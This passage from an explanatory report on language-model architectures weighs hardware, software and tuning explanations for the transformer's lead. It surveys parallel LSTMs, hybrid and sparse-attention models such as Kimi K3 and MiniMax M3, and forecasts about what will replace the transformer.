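Other ideas are at a disadvantage because they run poorly on the available hardware. Capsule networks, a design for image recognition, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and TPUs. Hooker estimated that a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so manufacturers mostly design for models that already have commercial uses. Hooker acknowledged that it is hard to know whether a neglected idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

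*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the argument to transformers, warning that chips specialised for them could hold back alternatives such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage in several rounds. That example is weak evidence about self-attention, because most text diffusion models are transformers.

### How software and chips adapted to attention

At first, attention didn't make full use of GPUs. For a text of 8,192 tokens, each head computes about 67 million scores, and early software wrote them all to the GPU's slow main memory and then read them back. FlashAttention, a program that Tri Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022, processes the scores in blocks small enough for the chip's fast memory. Softmax divides by a total over all the tokens, which isn't available until the end, so FlashAttention keeps a running total and rescales its partial result whenever it finds a higher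 score. It produces the same output much faster.

Dao, who also co-invented Mamba, has helped rewrite FlashAttention for each new generation of chips. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for Nvidia's B200 that runs up to 1.3 times as fast as Nvidia's own software and up to 2.7 times as fast as a version in Triton, a simpler programming language for GPUs. A few months later, *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) reported another 7.3 percent gain on average with a program written in an extension of Triton. These programs all compute essentially the same function on the same chip, so programming effort alone can more than double the speed of attention, an advantage that a new rival architecture starts without.

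NVIDIA's chips have changed as well. The B200 doubled the speed of matrix multiplication but not of the exponentials in softmax. In a typical block, attention needs 512 matrix operations for every exponential, yet Zadouri and colleagues estimate that the two kinds of work take equally long. NVIDIA then doubled the speed of exponentials in the next version, Blackwell Ultra, which made the forward pass of attention about 35 percent faster at 8-bit precision. Plain linear attention gains little from faster exponentials because it has no softmax.

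*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can influence hardware as well as adapt to it. So far, much of that influence has favored the transformer, even at companies that want to replace the GPU. Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) describes transformer-like models for a chip that computes with random signals. The company expects such chips to lead eventually to entirely new kinds of models, but it chose this design for now because transformers account for so much of today's computing.

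Fixed-state layers got comparable software in 2023. Linear attention needs far fewer operations than softmax attention on long texts, but most implementations were slower than FlashAttention on texts of 2,000 to 4,000 tokens. Processing one token at a time takes the least arithmetic but can't use the matrix units. Yang and colleagues wrote fast software for the chunked method, which takes about twice as much arithmetic with chunks of 64 tokens and heads of width 64 but can do most of it on those units. With this software, the linear attention layer ran faster than FlashAttention-2 even on texts of about 1,000 tokens.

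*Speed Always Wins* (2025), a survey of efficient architectures, counts such software among the key reasons that linear models developed and spread quickly. This supports the hardware explanation, because linear attention had existed for years before it became fast in practice. But speed wasn't the only improvement, since Yang and colleagues also added gates that made the models more accurate.

### An LSTM that trains in parallel

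The best test of the hardware explanation is to remove the LSTM's sequential bottleneck and then scale it. Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *ParaRNN*, did this at Apple. An LSTM's updates can't be merged directly because they aren't linear. Danieli and colleagues therefore treated the updates for a text of $L$ tokens as $L$ equations to solve together:

$$h_l = f(h_{l-1}, x_l), \qquad l = 1, \dots, L$$

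Here $x_l$ is the input at token $l$ and $h_l$ is the state after it. The program guesses all the states at once and computes the error $r_l$, the difference between what the update would produce and the guess. It then approximates $f$ near the guess by a linear function with slopes $J_l$, and finds the corrections $\delta_l$ from

$$\delta_l = J_l\,\delta_{l-1} + r_l$$

This is a linear recurrence, so a computer can merge its steps in parallel, as it does for modern fixed-state layers. The program adds the corrections to its guesses and repeats the process, and three rounds were enough. For 2,048 tokens, each round needs about 11 stages of merging, so all three take about 33 stages instead of 2,048 steps. The parallel version ran up to 665 times as fast as the step-by-step version.

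The researchers simplified the LSTM so that entries of its memory no longer mix inside the layer, which means multiplying the matrices $J_l$ takes little computation. They replaced the attention in a transformer with this LSTM and trained the result alongside an ordinary transformer and Mamba-2, on the same text and with roughly 20 tokens per parameter. They ran the same small search for each design at every size, over three learning rates and three values of weight decay, which keeps parameters from growing too large. The table gives perplexities, where lower is better.

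| Nominal size | Transformer | Parallel LSTM | Mamba-2 | Extra time per training step, LSTM over transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 17.00 | 18.40 | 16.49 | 43% |
| 1 billion | 12.90 | 13.11 | 12.26 | 50% |
| 2.9 billion | 10.97 | 10.87 | 10.13 | 50% |
| 7 billion | 9.55 | 9.16 | 8.62 | 38% |

The LSTM's loss was 0.08 higher than the transformer's at the smallest size and 0.04 lower at the largest. At the rate its loss was falling, the transformer would have needed about 70 percent more compute to match the LSTM at 7 billion parameters, which is more than the LSTM's extra training time. Gundlach and colleagues found the reverse, with the LSTM having the worse slope. Their LSTM had a single layer and learned from only 32 tokens at a time, while this one had the transformer's depth, shortcuts and feed-forward stages and learned from 2,048. The parts of the transformer outside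 self-attention may therefore have produced much of the difference in slope.

However, the transformer was probably weaker than it could have been. Mamba-2's loss was 0.05 lower than the transformer's at the nominal 1-billion-parameter size, whereas Lahoti and colleagues measured a lead of only 0.004 at a similar size and the same context length. Mamba-2 may therefore be a better baseline for the LSTM. From the 1-billion size upward, the LSTM's loss stayed about 0.06 to 0.07 higher than Mamba-2's, so the gap neither widened nor narrowed much as the models grew. The LSTM also had a short convolution borrowed from Mamba, which the transformer lacked.

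Despite these reservations, the result counts against the strong form of the design explanation. A recurrent network with a fixed-size memory and a long chain of updates showed no sign of falling behind at up to 7 billion parameters. But contexts of 2,048 tokens don't test the memory much, so the result doesn't show that such an LSTM could match attention on long texts.

### Unequal tuning

Researchers have spent years tuning the transformer's initial weights, learning rates and normalisation, and far less time tuning any rival's. An untuned design can appear to scale badly, especially if its best settings change with size and nobody adjusts them. A single change can matter a lot for both transformers and their rivals. Removing dropout did for Gundlach and colleagues' LSTM, and normalising queries and keys did for Siems and colleagues' transformer.

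Tuning is a poor explanation for how the lead began, though. By 2017, researchers had worked on recurrent networks for years, yet the first transformers beat them at translation. Later refinements to the transformer also seem too minor to account for the gap, at least in small models. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, undoing four of them hurt a transformer's performance far less than switching to an LSTM did. Some rivals, such as Zhang and colleagues' hybrids, have also done well with settings borrowed from transformers.

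Hardware and tuning are hard to separate because slow designs get fewer experiments, and a small disadvantage on the hardware can grow into a large one in tuning. Stanić and colleagues' faster LSTM still trained at a fifth of the transformer's speed, so a team with a fixed number of GPUs could have tried only a fifth as many settings for it in the same time.

A clean test would give each architecture the same number of trial runs at several sizes and search over every setting that matters, including the optimiser, the initial weights and the network's shape. The existing tests are much narrower. Danieli and colleagues varied two settings, and Gundlach and colleagues searched mainly over the learning rate. Even an equal number of trials would favour the transformer if its search started from settings found over years of earlier work. A stricter test would start each architecture's search from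 random settings.

The role of hardware hasn't been tested as directly. That would require training large models of each kind on chips that aren't built around matrix multiplication. The nearest substitute is to compare architectures at equal numbers of operations, as Gundlach and colleagues did. The LSTM's slowness on a GPU can't have directly caused the gap they measured, but it may have caused it indirectly, because slow training discourages researchers from using deep networks and long training texts.

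### Does suiting the hardware count as scaling?

One reply to the hardware explanation is that an architecture's scalability depends partly on how well it suits the available machines. Hooker notes that people often think of an algorithm's scalability as how much its performance improves with the available resources. If those resources are measured in GPU hours, an ordinary LSTM scales badly, however much it learns from each operation.

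This reply is strongest for parallel training. Training a very large model in a reasonable time requires doing many calculations at once, so long chains of steps would be a problem on almost any hardware. Reusing each number many times after fetching it also helps on most chips, because moving data takes a lot of time and energy. The reply is weaker for fast exponentials, because Nvidia could double their speed between two versions of one chip.

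But self-attention's main rivals can now train in parallel too, including fixed-state layers, which can also use the matrix units, and even a simplified LSTM. The reply helps explain why nobody trained a recurrent GPT-3 in 2020, but it is a much weaker reason to expect that large models will always need attention.

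## What do the leading models use, and what do their builders expect next?

Most developers who published the design of a large language model in 2026 had stopped using full attention in at least some layers. Some replaced most of their attention layers with fixed-state layers. A larger group kept attention in every layer but made it more efficient.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and whose architecture is therefore public. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish the designs of their leading models, so outsiders don't know whether these models are ordinary transformers, hybrids or something else.

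### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released its largest hybrid, Kimi K3, in July 2026. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token. Of its 93 layers, 69 use Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), the fixed-state layer from the company's earlier Kimi Linear, and 24 use full attention with compressed keys and values. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka describes K3 as essentially a production version of Kimi Linear. K3 has 58 times as many parameters as Kimi Linear and almost exactly the same share of attention layers.

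K3 shows that a hybrid can work at a scale far beyond any of the controlled tests. Moonshot AI acknowledges in *Kimi K3* (2026) that the model's overall performance trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest closed models at the time. Its model card compares K3 with five other models on 13 tests of reasoning, knowledge and coding. K3 scores highest on three, and Fable 5 or Sol scores highest on the other ten. One of those three is a test of reasoning over long texts, where K3 scored 74.7 and the next best model 74.3. The lead is negligible, but a model with so few attention layers might have been expected to do badly.

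Moonshot AI also reports that K3 has about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of its predecessor, K2, which used full attention in every layer. This presumably means K2's recipe would need about 2.5 times as much compute to match K3's performance. However, the company credits the gain to a combination of KDA, attention residuals, a sparser mixture of experts, and better training and data recipes.

The company's smaller experiments give a rough idea of how much the hybrid design contributed. Switching to a hybrid improved compute efficiency by a factor of about 1.16, and adding attention residuals improved it by about 1.25. If both gains held at K3's size and multiplied, they would account for a factor of 1.45. The other changes would then have to account for a further factor of 1.7, so the hybrid design would be one of the smaller contributors.

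Nobody outside the company can check this estimate. Moonshot AI hasn't disclosed how many tokens it trained K3 on, which chips it used or for how long, according to Wallstreetcn's article on K3's pretraining, *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*. There is also no known model that has full attention in every layer but is otherwise identical to K3. Raschka says that, in general, a finished model's quality or speed can't be credited to its mix of layers without a matched comparison, because the data, experts, numerical precision and software also differ.

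### From full attention to sparse attention

K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out in October 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with much more post-training, which teaches a finished base model to do useful tasks. The company didn't repeat the pretraining. It kept all 69 KDA layers but converted the 24 full-attention layers to DeepSeek Sparse Attention.

Sparse attention works in three steps:

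1. A small extra network, called the indexer, gives every earlier token a cheap relevance score for the current token.
2. The layer keeps the tokens with the highest scores, up to 2,048 in K3.1 Pro.
3. The layer applies ordinary softmax attention to those tokens and ignores the rest.

In a text of a million tokens, each query therefore attends to about 0.2 percent of what came before. Unlike a fixed-state layer, sparse attention discards nothing. A token that the indexer doesn't select now is still available at the next step, so the recall limit of a constant-size memory doesn't apply. However, the stored keys and values keep growing with the text. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists storage of 27 KiB per token for K3 and 33 KiB for K3.1 Pro, so sparse attention reduced computation but not memory.

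K3.1 Pro has no full-attention layers left, although K3 was trained with them. Alibaba did something similar with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) explains that one layer in four used full attention for most of pretraining, and that the team replaced those layers with sparse attention in a later stage. These models show that a finished model doesn't need full attention, but not whether they would have learned as well without it during training.

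### What other developers chose

The table shows how some of the best-known models with published designs mix information across tokens.

| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Fixed-state layers | Attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 2.8 trillion | 69 | 24 full |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 2.8 trillion | 69 | 24 sparse |
| Qwen3.5 (largest version described) | Alibaba | 397 billion | 45 | 15 full |
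| Nemotron 3 Ultra | NVIDIA | 550 billion | 48 | 12 full |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Z.ai | 320 billion | 34 | 11 sparse |
| GLM-5.4 | Z.ai | About 750 billion | None | 78 sparse, 28 of them used twice |
| DeepSeek V4 | DeepSeek | 1.6 trillion | None | 61 compressed |
| MiniMax M3 | MiniMax | 428 billion | None | 3 full, 57 sparse |
| Inkling | Thinking Machines Lab | 975 billion | None | 11 full, 55 local |

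The hybrids use similar proportions of attention layers. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) compares seven hybrids from 2026 and finds a median of one attention layer in four. That ratio also did best, though only slightly, in the controlled tests of Kimi Linear and Olmo Hybrid. The agreement between companies is weak evidence that one in four is ideal, because they copy each other. For example, Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash uses Moonshot AI's KDA layers. Ant Group's largest Ling 3.0 model uses less attention than most, with seven KDA layers for every attention layer.

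Hybrids use much less memory than full attention, but a model can also save memory without fixed-state layers. DeepSeek V4, released in April 2026, uses attention in every layer but applies it to compressed versions of the earlier keys and values. By Raschka's figures, V4 stores 9.6 KiB per token, about a third of what K3 stores. For a text of a million tokens, that is roughly 10 GiB for V4 and 27 GiB for K3.

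Among the newest large models, hybrids are a minority. Raschka lists 12 models with at least 250 billion parameters for October and November 2026. Only two, K3.1 Pro and the Ling model, have fixed-state layers. The other ten have attention in every layer but restrict or compress it in most or all layers. Some smaller models still use full attention throughout. IBM's 30-billion-parameter Granite 4.1 has it in all 64 layers, and IBM improved the model mainly through post-training.

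Z.ai's choices are a reason not to rank these approaches. In August it released a hybrid, GLM-5.3-Flash, and in November it described GLM-5.4, a larger model that has sparse attention in every layer and runs the middle layers twice. Z.ai had access to its own test results and still chose differently for the two models, perhaps because its priorities for a fast, cheap model and a flagship differ.

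### Why MiniMax went back to full attention

The Chinese company MiniMax built a large hybrid model and then abandoned the design. MiniMax-Text-01 combined full attention with Lightning Attention, a form of linear attention. The company's M2, a 230-billion-parameter model released in October 2025, used full attention in all 62 layers.

Haohai Sun, who led M2's pretraining, explained the decision that month in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* The hybrid looked as good as full attention on the benchmarks MiniMax used when developing Text-01, but at larger scale it was clearly worse at complex reasoning that links several pieces of information. The team then devised a small test for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention. But they didn't know whether the test would still predict real performance in an even larger model, or whether the hybrid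 had other weaknesses they hadn't thought to measure.

This is a serious problem for anyone choosing an architecture by experiment. Sun writes that as tasks get harder, it takes far more compute to get a statistically meaningful result. A company that studies attention that needs less compute because it is short of compute may not have enough to run the experiments that would show whether it is good enough. The result of an experiment can also reverse a month later, after the training data have changed.

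Sun's other reasons were about engineering. Much of the running time of many linear attention layers goes to moving data from the chip's memory, even in training. These layers are also more sensitive to rounding errors than full attention, and this sensitivity had caused serious trouble when MiniMax used reinforcement learning to train M1, an earlier hybrid. They also worked poorly with prefix caching and speculative decoding, two methods that make models cheaper to run. Prefix caching saves the work done on a text so that the model needn't process it again. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. Sun thought all these problems could be solved.

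MiniMax gave no figures for the reasoning deficit of its early hybrid. The M2 technical report directly compares full attention with a mixture of full and local attention, but neither version has fixed-state layers. According to Raschka's summary in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, both versions scored 99 on two retrieval tasks with texts of 32,000 tokens. The main difference appeared only at 128,000 tokens, where the full-attention version scored 90 on a task that requires finding the most common words and the mixed version scored 72. After further training, each version did better on some of the general tests.

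Sun reports that in an early experiment, MiniMax tried to convert a model to local attention after it had started training with full attention. This also put the local-attention version at a disadvantage, because the model had already learned to use certain attention heads for distant tokens, and further training could hardly shift that role to other heads. Moonshot AI and Alibaba later successfully converted models to sparse attention late in training, perhaps because sparse attention lets every head keep attending to distant tokens, whereas local attention cuts them off.

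Sun wrote that MiniMax was still working on efficient attention and expected its benefits to emerge as text lengths grew faster than chips improved. Some readers took the company's account as proof that efficient attention doesn't work, and VentureBeat called the results "definitive". Scholak (2025), whose team was building hybrids, correctly replied in *Trouble in LA LA Land* that MiniMax hadn't said that.

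MiniMax's later models support this. M3, released in June 2026, uses sparse attention in 57 of its 60 layers, and its successor, released in October, uses it in all 60. So the company returned to full attention for less than a year, and it hasn't gone back to fixed-state layers.

Moonshot AI has dealt with several of the engineering problems. It wrote software for prefix caching with KDA and reports that more than 90 percent of the input in coding work comes from the cache. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, it also put a lower limit on KDA's decay rates, which keeps the numbers in a range that the GPU's fastest units can handle. MiniMax's experience is therefore better evidence about Lightning Attention and the software of 2025 than about hybrids in general. Ant Group kept using hybrids but switched from Lightning Attention in Ling 2.5 to KDA in its Ling 3.0 models.

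### The Rush–Frankle wager

Two AI researchers, Sasha Rush and Jonathan Frankle, have a bet on whether "a Transformer-like model" will still have the best results on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027. Frankle bet that one will, and Rush bet against it. The bet is at least four years old, since Potts (2022), in *Podcast episode*, linked to it in the notes to an interview with Rush.

The result may depend on what "Transformer-like" means. A trader on Manifold's prediction market *Is attention all you need?* reported asking Rush about mixtures of experts and being told that such a model is a transformer as long as its experts are. Another trader asked about hybrids, but the proposition doesn't settle whether they count.

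| Design of the leading model | Winner if hybrids count as Transformer-like | Winner if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Attention in every layer, full or sparse | Frankle | Frankle |
| Hybrid, such as Kimi K3 | Frankle | Rush |
| No attention | Rush | Rush |

An attention-free model is very unlikely to win. Published attention-free language models are far smaller than the leading open-weight models, and none is close to the best models in ability. So if hybrids count, Frankle has almost certainly won.

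If hybrids don't count as transformers, the answer depends on designs that the leading companies keep secret. Rush could win if one of their closed models is a hybrid, but nobody outside the company would know. An open hybrid is unlikely to decide the matter by itself, though the gap between open hybrids and the closed leaders is small on some tests. Moonshot AI reports that its open hybrid, K3.1 Pro, scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

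There are good arguments for both readings. Three quarters of K3's layers have no softmax attention, and self-attention gave the original transformer paper its title. But K3 still alternates token mixing and feed-forward stages, as a transformer does, and most of its parameters are in the experts, as in any large mixture-of-experts transformer.

Forecasters mostly favor Frankle. Manifold gave the proposition a 64 percent chance in April 2026. Metaculus, a forecasting site, opened nearly the same question in 2024, and 19 forecasters there put the chance at 98 percent in November 2025. Such a large gap suggests that the two groups were partly forecasting how someone would interpret the question. Manifold's 64 percent is also not a precise estimate, because the market uses play money and describes the bet more loosely.

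Two other markets, both on Manifold, define a new architecture in opposite ways. *Will there be a significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture* counts "a significant fusion of a transformer with other components" as a new architecture if the resulting model is also significantly better in some important way. That market stood at 39 percent in September 2025, with very few traders. *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* counted a recognisable modification of a transformer as a transformer. K3 could therefore resolve the first market in favour of a new architecture and the second in favour of transformers.

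For the scaling hypothesis, what a model is called matters less than the operations it uses. A win for Frankle with a hybrid model would show that leading models still contain some attention, but not that they need it in every layer or that scaling would have stopped without it.

### What builders expect next

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expects researchers to find another architecture that improves on transformers as much as transformers improved on LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 2023 compute budgets, moving from LSTMs to transformers cut the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of several hundred. Hybrids have so far cut it further by a factor of little more than 2 at best.

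In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, left Google, where he helped lead the Gemini models. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, announced that Shazeer would lead the company's architecture research, and Altman wrote that he had waited ten years to work with him, according to ifeng's *Transformer之父离开谷歌，奥特曼等了他十年* (2026). The article presents the move as a search for what comes after the transformer. It may be, but architecture research also includes work that would keep the transformer, such as better experts, attention that needs less compute, and new connections between layers. The appointment shows that OpenAI thinks architecture is worth a senior researcher's time, but it is little evidence of which architecture will win.

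In *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, Dubach says he thinks something will probably replace the transformer, because better engineering can't remove its worst properties, which are mathematical. He cites a proof by Duman Keles and colleagues that the computation in self-attention must grow with the square of the text's length, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. He also calculates that a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 320 GB of memory to store the keys and values for a million tokens.

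The proof concerns the standard attention operation, so a model can avoid the bound by using sparse attention or fixed-state layers, which compute something else. The memory figure is also out of date for the best designs. K3 has 40 times as many parameters as Dubach's example but needs less than a tenth of the memory for a text of that length. These limits are a strong reason to move away from full attention in every layer, and developers have mostly done so, but they are a weaker reason to expect an entirely new architecture.

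Some companies have staked their business on an alternative to transformers. Zuzanna Stamirowska, the chief executive of Pathway, argued for moving beyond them in *What Comes After Transformers?*, a podcast interview with Lorica (2026). Pathway wants models that learn from experience after their initial training and that reason in latent space, working through a problem in internal vectors instead of written words. These goals concern what a model can do more than how low its loss is for the same compute, so a company could achieve them without showing that transformers scale badly.

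The builders of large open-weight models expect less dramatic change. Sun wrote that "scaling remains the name of the game" and that longer contexts are one of the main problems. Moonshot AI plans to give its next flagship more parameters than K3, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu (2026). According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, the K3 report argues that open-model developers have recently put too much effort into post-training and too little into larger models and more data. For these companies, a new kind of layer is a way to scale further.

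Patel and Han depart further from Altman's view. In September 2026 they credited better data with most of the progress in pretraining, which would leave architecture a secondary role.

*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* compares Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with an earlier Qwen model that has 397 billion parameters. The new model used about a ninth of the training compute, yet it did better on eight of 14 benchmarks and trailed by at most 2.6 points on the others. Both models have three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer, so the choice between attention and fixed-state layers can't explain the saving. Better data may not be the whole explanation, because the team also changed the optimiser, the connections between layers and the way the model stores common word sequences.

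Post-training can also make a large difference. Huxiu reports that K3.1 Pro scored about 55 on a composite index of benchmarks from the testing company Artificial Analysis, up from about 44 for K3, with the same pretraining. One trader in the Manifold market on the Rush–Frankle wager had given up betting against transformers because they expected researchers to turn from new architectures to better reinforcement learning.

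Progress in pretraining has also sped up. In November 2026 OpenAI published a record of how well its base models predict the company's own code. From it, the evaluation group METR calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years. A new architecture could explain the acceleration, but so could better data, better optimisers or more compute. Separating these causes would require matched training runs, which neither OpenAI nor Moonshot AI has published.
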